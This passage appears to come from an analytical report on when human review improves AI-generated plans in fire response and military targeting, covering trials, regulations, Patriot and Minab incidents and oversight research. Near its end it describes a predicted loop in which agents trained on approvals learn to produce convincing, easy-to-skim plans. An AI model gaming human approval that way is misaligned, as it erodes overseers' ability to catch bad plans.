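The 48 percent is also a poor measure of how well these people do their normal jobs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told Breaking Defense that the tasks were deliberately outside their usual training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar data to read beforehand and forgot some of it under pressure. The company whose software achieved the 97 percent had reformatted all of that data for its software. The Air Force was also comparing the best of several programs with typical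 human performance.

DASH-3 provides little evidence on whether the software still had trouble with clouds, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

The published DASH-3 results don't include how many of the machine's plans were valid after a person had reviewed them, which is the figure that matters most for final authority. Later trials haven't filled this gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of software, one to identify possible actions, one to match weapons to them and one to build the courses of action. Two months later the analysis was still under way and the early results concerned speed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how the people using the software also acted as its expert evaluators.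 This is a good way to improve software quickly, but their evaluations are weak evidence of its quality because they were helping to shape it.

Linking programs also makes validity harder to maintain. If each of three steps is right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chain is right about 91 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, that falls to about 34 percent.

### When review raises the share of valid plans

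Let $q$ be the share of the machine's plans that are valid. The reviewer rejects a share $d$ of the invalid plans and a share $f$ of the valid ones. Another plan replaces each rejected plan, and $r$ is the chance that the replacement is valid.

Without review, the share of valid plans is $q$. With review, it is

$$q(1-f) + r\,[\,qf + (1-q)d\,].$$

The first term counts the good plans that she approves, and the second counts the valid replacements. Subtracting $q$ shows that review raises validity when

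$$(1-q)\,d\,r > q\,f\,(1-r).$$

The left side is the share of decisions in which a valid plan replaces a bad one, and the right side is the share in which a bad plan replaces a good one.

DASH-3 gives $q = 0.97$ for the share of the best software's plans that are valid, and $r = 0.48$ for the share of replacements that are valid if people write them. With those values, review raises the share of valid plans only if $d$, the fraction of bad plans the reviewer rejects, is more than about 35 times $f$, the fraction of good plans she rejects. Even a reviewer who caught every bad plan would lower the share of valid plans if she rejected more than about 3 percent of the good ones. If $q$ is instead the 70 percent from DASH-2, with the same human replacements, the threshold falls to about 2.5 times $f$.

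If an independent machine plan with the same initial chance of being good replaces the rejected one, then $r = q$. Review then improves what is carried out as long as the reviewer is more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one ($d > f$).

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 plans.

| Valid before review | What replaces a rejected plan | Valid after review |
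|---|---|---|
| 970 | A human plan, valid 48% of the time | 928 |
| 970 | An independent machine plan, valid 97% of the time | 985 |
| 700 | A human plan, valid 48% of the time | 750 |
| 700 | An independent machine plan, valid 70% of the time | 805 |

In the first row, the reviewer rejects 18 of the 30 invalid plans but also 97 of the 970 valid ones. About 55 of the 115 human replacements are valid, so her review leaves about 42 fewer valid plans than before. In the other three rows, the same reviewer increases the number of valid plans.

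Better software can therefore make the same reviewer harmful. If the correction in DASH-2 had raised validity from 70 to 90 percent, the required ratio of $d$ to $f$ would have risen from 2.5 to almost 10. A fire service that tests its commanders' reviews once and then updates the software can't assume the result still holds.

The required ratio of $d$ to $f$ also depends heavily on how good the human plans are. If people working on familiar problems wrote valid plans 80 percent of the time, the ratio for the best software would be about 8 instead of 35. A commander who corrects one detail, for example by pressing "South", may do even better, because she keeps the correct parts of the machine's plan.

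### Delay, unequal harm and shared errors

The condition above counts every invalid plan as equally bad and treats review as instantaneous. To include harm and delay, let $L_M$ be the loss from a bad machine plan, $L_R$ the loss from a bad replacement, and $c$ the average loss from making every plan wait for review. Review then reduces the total loss when

$$(1-q)\,d\,[L_M-(1-r)L_R] > q\,f\,(1-r)\,L_R + c.$$

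Suppose the machine's bad plans do ten times as much harm as bad human ones, perhaps because a person would never send residents toward the fire. With the DASH-3 figures and no delay, $d$ then has to be only about 1.8 times $f$. A reviewer can lower the share of valid plans and still be worth having if she prevents the most harmful plans. Review can also raise the share of valid plans and yet increase harm, for instance if the machine's errors are mostly small inefficiencies and the hurried human replacements are dangerous.

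Delay can outweigh the benefit of review because it affects the good plans too. Suppose that one in five of the assistant's evacuation plans is bad, and that the commander catches 60 percent of those and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the others. If the replacements are as good as the assistant's plans, her review raises the number of valid plans from 800 to 880 in 1,000. But if she takes a minute to judge each plan, about 250 of the 1,000 orders come too late, because the fire has a one-in-four chance of arriving early. If a late order is as bad as a bad plan, the review does more harm than good.

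Splitting the decision may let the commander review the route without delaying the evacuation. Firefighters can start knocking on doors at once while she checks the road, since the first residents need about two minutes to get outside.

Errors shared between plans are a further problem. If nobody has told the assistant about the broken-down lorry, its second plan may send the residents up the north road as well. Let $r_b$ be the chance that the replacement is valid when the first plan was bad. If first and second plans are equally good on average, and the reviewer's verdict depends only on whether the first plan is valid, $d$ still has to exceed only $f$, but the gain in validity is

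$$(d-f)(1-q)\,r_b.$$

For the best DASH-3 software and the same reviewer, review adds about 15 valid plans per 1,000 if errors in the first and second plans are independent. If the second plan is valid only a fifth of the time after a bad first one, the gain falls to 3. If the second plan always repeats the flaw, the gain is zero and the delay makes review a net loss. When the commander rejects a plan, the assistant should therefore ask her what is wrong with it, or at least build the next plan from different assumptions.

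The commander can also share the machine's errors. If both rely on the same six-hour-old road report, she will approve the plan for the same reason the machine proposed it, so her $d$ will be low no matter how carefully she reviews it.

### An alert that dispatchers could ignore

The best evidence from real emergencies comes from a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A patient whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes, and dispatchers can talk the caller through them once they recognise the arrest. The software recalculated the probability of an arrest every second and showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen when that probability passed a threshold. The dispatcher could follow the alert or ignore it.

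Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised 5,242 calls that machine-learning software flagged as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in half the calls, and in the other half the software only recorded it. After excluding false alarms and certain other calls, the researchers compared 654 confirmed arrests.

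| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, 85.0 percent compared with 77.5 percent. In the group that saw the alerts, dispatchers still missed 22 arrests that the software had flagged.

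The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, since about four in five were false. If the dispatchers in both groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest, though only a 2.7 percent increase in all ambulances dispatched. Whether the dispatchers' judgement was worth keeping depends on whether sending those ambulances does more harm than missing an arrest. When a patient is dying, 28 unnecessary trips may well be justified, provided enough ambulances remain for everyone else.

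The trial can't rule out a useful benefit from the alerts, because its result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly seven percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The trial is still strong evidence that software can be better than people at a task without making them much better at it. Dispatchers had six weeks of general training, and the researchers later concluded that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the software.

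The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out. With only an alert and the caller's voice, a dispatcher had little way to tell a true alarm from a false one. Few trials could settle whether reasons would have helped. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a 2026 review, found that researchers had seldom tested dispatch software on live calls, and the randomised trial it describes is the Copenhagen one.

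The Copenhagen study tested whether a machine's advice improves a human decision. Because the researchers recorded what the software would have done on every call, their data can also be used to test whether human review improves a machine's decision.

### What hundreds of experiments found about people working with AI

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. A $g$ of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

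People with AI did 0.64 better on average than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54.

In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings bear directly on final authority. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the machine's.

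The hotel task had only two possible answers, so overturning the AI always turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Review could therefore improve accuracy only if $(1-q)d > qf$, where $q$ is the AI's accuracy and $d$ and $f$ are the rates at which people overturned its wrong and right answers. Because the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people had to overturn its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate of its right ones, and they fell short of that.

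Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

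Both negative figures probably exaggerate the loss somewhat. The combination is compared with the higher of two noisy measurements, and the higher one tends to be too high by chance. That bias is unlikely to explain the sharp difference between tasks where people were stronger and tasks where the AI was stronger.

These results suggest that routine human approval would make plans worse for the DASH-3 problems, where the best software was far ahead, but that combining people and software is more promising for problems like those in DASH-2, where both made errors at similar rates. However, in most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, people chose among fixed answers, whereas a commander can rewrite part of a plan. In the few experiments where people created something with AI, the combination did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could have been due to chance.

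The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits having the commander check the road while the software works out the timetable. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 analysis, but made no significant difference in the 2024 one. Neither pattern proves cause and effect, because experiments that divided the work or gave explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

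### A test for the warehouse assistant

A fire service that wants to know whether its commanders improve the assistant's plans has to measure $q$, $d$, $f$ and $r$ on the kind of incident it handles. It can do this in a simulator with the real screen, repeated radio interruptions, and a fire that advances on schedule even if no one has responded.

The service needs to know how each incident would end under three arrangements.

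| Arrangement | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | The commander plans without seeing the assistant's plan | $r$, if she would write the replacement |
| Machine only | The simulator carries out the assistant's plan at once | $q$ |
| Human review | The commander approves, changes or rejects the assistant's plan | $d$, $f$ and the cost of delay |

The first two can use the same incidents. As in Copenhagen, the assistant can compute a plan and hide it while the commander works alone, and the simulator can later run both plans from the same starting point. In the review runs, the simulator can also run the plan as it stood before review. The service can then count how many plans the commander improved and how many she made worse.

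Comparing each plan before and after review requires far fewer plans than comparing two separate sets of incidents. Suppose that 80 percent of plans are valid and review raises that to about 84 percent by correcting 58 invalid plans in every 1,000 and making 21 valid ones invalid. A paired test needs about 420 plans to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, while comparing separate sets would take about 1,700 plans in each. Twenty commanders could judge 21 plans each in an afternoon, though the service should add some more because plans judged by the same person aren't fully independent.

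To measure $d$, the service has to plant faults, since good software may produce too few by itself. They should resemble errors that planners and pilots have actually faced:

- The plan uses a road that a driver has just reported blocked over the radio.
- It sends equipment that doesn't suit the conditions, like the infrared weapon in cloud.
- It leaves out a necessary step, such as sending rescuers before the evacuation.
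- It does everything the commander asked for and also cancels the ambulances.

A test of human review should include sound plans that look odd, such as a long detour around roadworks, because these are the good plans a commander is most likely to reject.

If half the plans contain faults, commanders will become more suspicious than they would be at work, and both $d$ and $f$ will probably be too high. A reasonable test starts with faults in one plan out of five, followed by a long session in which faults are rare. The service can then put the measured $d$ and $f$ into the formula with the software's true validity. To show with 95 percent confidence that her $f$ is below 3 percent, a reviewer has to approve about 100 sound plans without rejecting any.

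Half the commanders should start with the human-only runs and half with the review runs, so that practice doesn't favour one arrangement, as it may have in the first DASH trial. People who didn't build the software should judge the plans against criteria written beforehand, without knowing who wrote each plan. Two judges should score each plan separately to check whether they agree. If they often disagree, "valid" has no clear meaning and small differences can't be trusted.

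The service should record when each plan appeared, when the commander answered, which facts she opened, and whether she approved, changed or rejected the plan or let the time run out. It should also record whether the original plan and any replacement would have worked. The times can show when a commander probably approved a plan without checking it. If she approves a plan after two seconds and it takes 15 seconds to read, she hasn't checked it, unless she had already reached the same plan herself.

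### Why an override rate alone proves little

Organisations can easily count how often people overrule a machine, but a high override rate does not by itself show that people have real control. The rate, $qf + (1-q)d$, combines mistaken rejections of valid plans with correct rejections of invalid ones. The three invented reviewers below each review 1,000 plans, 800 of them valid, and reject 160. Humans replace the rejected plans with their own, which are valid 48 percent of the time.

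| Reviewer | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Valid plans after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 120 | 40 | 837 |
| Rejects at random | 32 | 128 | 749 |
| Rejects only good plans | 0 | 160 | 717 |

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If the software is right 97 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer would overrule 3 percent of its plans, while a commander who had stopped reading them because of automation bias might overrule none. Their override rates over a few dozen plans would not be enough to tell them apart.

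Recording whether each override was correct helps, but it leaves out the bad plans that people approved. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who ignored every alert would have been correct about four times in five, but would have missed every cardiac arrest that only the software detected. Approvals need checking too, so after real incidents a fire service could replay a random sample of approved plans alongside the rejected ones, using what it has since learned about the roads, the wind and the residents.

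## What rules require of the human decision-maker, and what has happened in use

Few rules require testing whether a commander's review improves the assistant's plans. Most require something easier to inspect, such as a person assigned to watch the system or a button that stops it. A fire service could meet those requirements even if its commander approved every plan without reading it.

### European law on emergency dispatch

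The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. If the warehouse were in the EU, the assistant would almost certainly count as high-risk because it can dispatch fire engines. A product that only planned evacuation routes might not. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

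Article 14 covers human oversight. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively "during the period in which they are in use", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The full text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the design to let the overseer do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

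- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Another article obliges the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An assistant that sends fire engines immediately and informs the commander could therefore comply if the commander can stop it. The article also doesn't set a minimum time for stepping in. A thirty-second veto window that a busy commander can't use is hard to reconcile with the requirement that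 people can "effectively" oversee the system, but no regulator has had to rule on this because the article doesn't apply yet.

It will apply to dispatch software from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The original date was August 2026. The law that postponed it came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A system built to an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

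A buyer therefore can't yet know how an inspector will judge oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the warehouse screen has a "Keep inside" button, but it would take an experiment to find out whether commanders press it when they should.

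*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, by a former volunteer or worker in two Spanish emergency services, warns that oversight will become a "rubber-stamp" unless policy accounts for people's biases when using AI systems. Awareness of automation bias, which the Act requires, is probably a weak protection, since even the trained pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment missed many conflicts.

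### American policy on autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement beforehand, by choosing where, when and against what the weapon may act. The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot, although people often think it does. It also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

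The department's most senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with crews against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a similar exemption for missile defence in a bill that would otherwise require a person's approval in real time. The article uses the exemption to argue for "autonomy bounded in advance by human command", which amounts to advance authorisation. The argument is sound for an incoming missile, but it doesn't automatically extend to targets such as buildings, where a person has time to decide.

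This directive mainly concerns weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so it is a poor fit for a planning assistant, which recommends targets but doesn't fire anything. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI more generally or set specific tests for it. President Trump has ordered an update to the policy, and some Democrats in Congress fear that the update will weaken human control.

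### Advice to fire services

Most guidance for fire services is voluntary. In *AI risk management*, Smith and Falkestein-Smith suggest that American departments adapt a general risk framework from the national standards institute NIST. Departments would scrutinise tools with more autonomy more closely and give the highest priority to tasks affecting life safety. Sampl, Smith and colleagues suggest guidelines for AI in firefighters' electronic safety equipment. According to FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator*, the technology executive Dan Chuparkoff told a conference of fire chiefs in August 2026 that people should review AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher or the situation is less familiar.

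This advice is sensible in an office, but at a fire the unfamiliar decisions with the highest stakes may also be the ones with the least time. A commander who follows it literally could then spend longest on the plans that most need a quick decision. Chuparkoff also argued that a 40 percent chance of being right would be unacceptable for the decision facing an incident commander. Whether it is acceptable depends on what happens if the commander does nothing, as the warehouse evacuation shows.

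Other services have barely begun to write rules for the human decision-maker. Britain's Fire Standards Board (2026) lists AI among the emerging topics on which it might write a standard. The Queensland Fire Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* (2026) promises a "human-centric approach", a phrase too general for a designer to work out what should happen when the commander doesn't respond. A survey of fire chiefs, announced by FireRescue1, led its organisers to recommend trying operational AI first where the risk is low.

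| Text | Force | Must a person be present? | Must they be able to overrule? | Must they have information and time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for dispatch software from December 2027 | Someone must oversee the system but needn't approve each action | Yes, and to stop it | Information, yes; no minimum time |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the US Defense Department | Not for every use of force | Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off | Understandable displays and training; no minimum time |
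| Smith and Falkestein-Smith's advice | Voluntary | No such duty | No such duty | More scrutiny where lives are at risk; no minimum time |

Where no law applies, a department can start using AI before it has dealt with known risks. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that Seattle's fire department has used AI on live emergency medical calls since 2023 without addressing a 2019 memo that warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race. Experts want the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation. If dispatchers don't know that the software handles an accent badly, their power to overrule it does little to protect callers with that accent.

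### When AI models should stop and ask

If a language model runs the assistant, its developer has trained it to behave in certain ways before the fire service adds any rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 acknowledges that waiting for a person can greatly delay a long task. It says Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question while continuing other work, or making choices that people can see and reverse. Claude should be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before one.

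OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec puts more weight on an agreement made beforehand. The model and the user should settle which smaller goals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. The agreement should also include a time or condition at which the model stops unless someone renews its permission, much like the expiry date that an advance authorisation needs. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values because it expects more capable models to need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The most basic of these values is faithfulness to human intent.

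Both companies are writing mainly for people whose work can wait. If a model pauses before deleting a folder, the user loses only a few minutes, but a fire keeps moving while a model pauses before ordering an evacuation. For a fire, the more useful part of Anthropic's guidance is its advice to keep working while waiting for an answer. The assistant could ask the commander about the road and meanwhile alert the ambulances, which she can easily send back.

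Neither document guarantees what a model will do at a particular fire. A fire service should therefore put its deadlines and limits into separate software that the model can't change, along with a stop command that works regardless of the model's output.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system uses software to classify what its radar detects, and it can fire by itself or wait for its crew to act. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The two accidents happened in different ways.

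On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the weapons Iraq had. The crew's training had concentrated on general threats, not on recognising false alarms, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing.

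On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. Olson and Sarter would call this an implementation conflict. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army had tried to put a human step between a warning and a launch, but bringing the launchers to "ready" removed that step without anyone deciding to shoot.

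A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and reported in 2005. It proposed better identification of friendly aircraft, a better shared picture of the airspace, and more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It noted that the Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war it operated amid about 41,000 allied sorties and had only nine engagements with ballistic missiles. Even if the software misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones.

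John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the Patriot for decades, argued that giving crews more control would not be enough on its own, because they had learned to trust the system too readily and their training consisted largely of routine drills. They needed far more expertise to supervise it well. The Tornado shootdown supports his argument, because that crew did have a decision to make but lacked the knowledge to make it well within a minute.

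### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. According to ABC17 News, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has demonstrated how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Before Maven, this work required eight or nine separate systems.

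Public reporting supports some claims about the strike much better than others.

| Question | What the reports support |
|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | A preliminary Pentagon report found the US responsible for an unintentional strike, according to the New York Times, as Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* relays |
| Was the information out of date? | Probably, according to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* |
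| Was Maven part of the first day's attacks? | Yes; Bloomberg reported that it enabled the coordinated strikes on 1,000 targets, according to Keating |
| Did an error by the software put the school on the list? | Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, according to Just Security |
| Did people have a warning? | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, but the Pentagon hasn't publicly completed its investigation, Just Security adds |

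The strike therefore doesn't prove that AI chose a school as a target. If the reports about the warnings are right, at least part of the failure lay with people who could have stopped and checked. Admiral Cooper, speaking for the US military during the war, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may have been true of the Minab strike, which still hit the school.

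The pace of the attacks is a stronger reason for concern about the software. Just Security describes the 1,000 targets as ten times the number the military could process before Maven. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is one target every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and some targets may have been ready long before. At the same error rate, ten times as many targets would produce ten times as many mistakes. To keep the number of mistakes constant, the military would have had to cut its error rate by 90% while making each decision faster.

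Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Based on public evidence, Maven supported the chain that day but did not control it. Software in a supporting role can still change how many strikes people approve and how much they know about each one.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

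During the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that this belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report. An analyst had used AI, and the report misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

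CNN's sources are anonymous, and its report doesn't explain what the analyst asked the AI to do. The AI may have invented the cargo, misread a real document or summarised a bad source accurately. The report also doesn't explain how the error came to light. If the person who caught it was reviewing the plan, rather than coming across the error by chance, that would count in favour of human oversight.

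The officers planning the boarding had full authority to refuse it. Someone had used AI about four steps earlier, while establishing facts, and by the time the claim reached the officers it looked like an analyst's finding. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. If the warehouse assistant misread a radio message, the commander would likewise see a road report, with no sign that it was a guess.

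### When human approval becomes a formality

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish proposed the term "moral crumple zone", by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. This is the same situation as the responsibility-authority double bind, but Elish's term emphasizes who benefits from it.

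The legal scholar Ben Green made a related argument in 2022 about governments that require people to oversee algorithms. People often can't provide the oversight these policies expect, but the requirement makes it easier to justify using a flawed system. Green proposed that an agency first show that the software is suitable for the decision, and then show by experiment that people can oversee it.

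The most direct version of this criticism for today's software comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI agent takes many steps, quickly, and asks its user to approve some of them. The user has too much to read and begins to approve without paying attention.
2. As the agent does more of the work, the user practises less. She gradually loses the knowledge and judgement that she needs to recognise a bad plan.
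3. Developers may count her approvals as evidence that the agent did well, and train the next version on them. The agent then learns to produce plans that look convincing and are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

Evidence from aviation, medicine and programming supports the first two steps. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the second an irony of automation, because operators have to take over in the hardest cases but automation has left them with less practice at handling those cases. The third step is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop but don't measure. It would affect the warehouse only if the supplier trained its software on commanders' approvals.

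The paper is a review and an argument, with no experiment of its own, and much of the recent evidence concerns programmers who work with an agent for hours a day. An incident commander may use her assistant for only twenty minutes in a week. She is therefore less likely than a programmer or a targeting officer to be fatigued by constant approvals, and more likely to lack practice, because serious fires are rare.

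Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that explanations help, but reply that they can also increase misplaced trust, and that no display can make up for an exhausting shift. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They think this relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated, and that a system serving people with conflicting needs will always have some failures. For a narrow task, this last reply is the weakest of the three, because human review can do harm if the planner is much better than the reviewer, even if the planner is imperfect, as the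 figures from the DASH trials suggest.

None of this shows that removing the human would be safer. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and chose not to alert his superiors. His doubt was enough because the warning would go no further unless he passed it on. Under a veto window, he would have had to act on that doubt before time ran out. One success can't show how often people in his position would be right, but it does show that whether a person is a real safeguard or a formality can depend on what happens when they do nothing.

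### Limiting how much one person approves

The simplest reply to the criticism is to ask people to make fewer decisions. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that soldiers using Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, often spent about 20 seconds on each name and acted as a "rubber stamp". Keating notes that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military has disputed this account. If it is accurate, a reviewer was handling up to 180 names an hour, and as many as 18 of them could have been wrong.

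A limit needn't slow an operation if the organisation hires enough reviewers. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, 28 reviewers could finish in one day. That is a substantial staff, but small compared with the force needed to strike 1,000 targets.

Research on medical alerts indirectly supports this idea. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. This suggests that people pay less attention to each message as the number grows. But the clinicians ignored advice, whereas critics of human approval fear that people will accept it. The study also didn't measure how many plans a commander can judge in an hour, which a fire service would have to test in its own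 simulator.

The limit at the warehouse should be set in minutes, because one fire produces few requests but they arrive together. Three actions in the authority table need the commander's consent. If she takes a minute and a half to read and judge each request, all three take four and a half minutes, but she has only two minutes before the evacuation request passes to the officer at the flats. The assistant should therefore show her the evacuation request first and send the water curtain request straight to the engine's officer.

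### Checking the facts behind a plan

Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that after the strike on Minab, Palantir changed Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This addresses the probable cause, and a machine can do it for every target without fatigue. But there is no public evidence yet of how many errors the change catches.

The value of a software check depends on what it checks against. If the software rereads the database that mislabeled the school, it will repeat the error. It needs a separate source, such as a recent satellite image, and the date someone last confirmed the building's use. If commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence, they might have bypassed another warning too. For a strike on a fixed building, a missing confirmation should probably block the order until a second person, who isn't responsible for the pace of the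 attack, has looked at the evidence. A commander at a fire shouldn't face such a block, because delaying an evacuation by two minutes could kill the people it is meant to protect.

In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes human verification before lethal action, reports afterwards on where the AI's choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. Such investigations are necessary because people can't know whether fixing the software will prevent the next mistake if they can't agree on whether it caused the last one. Mackiewicz's own list of incidents attributes an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 to faulty automated cues, but the US Air Force's inspector general, who investigated the strike, blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

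### Practising without the assistant

Using automation may weaken people's ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth that could become cancerous fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent a few months after. The study compared two periods and wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

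Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound, even if they had practised it little. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the result makes sense. A commander who stops planning evacuations would likewise still remember how to use a radio but might forget to ask who can't manage the stairs.

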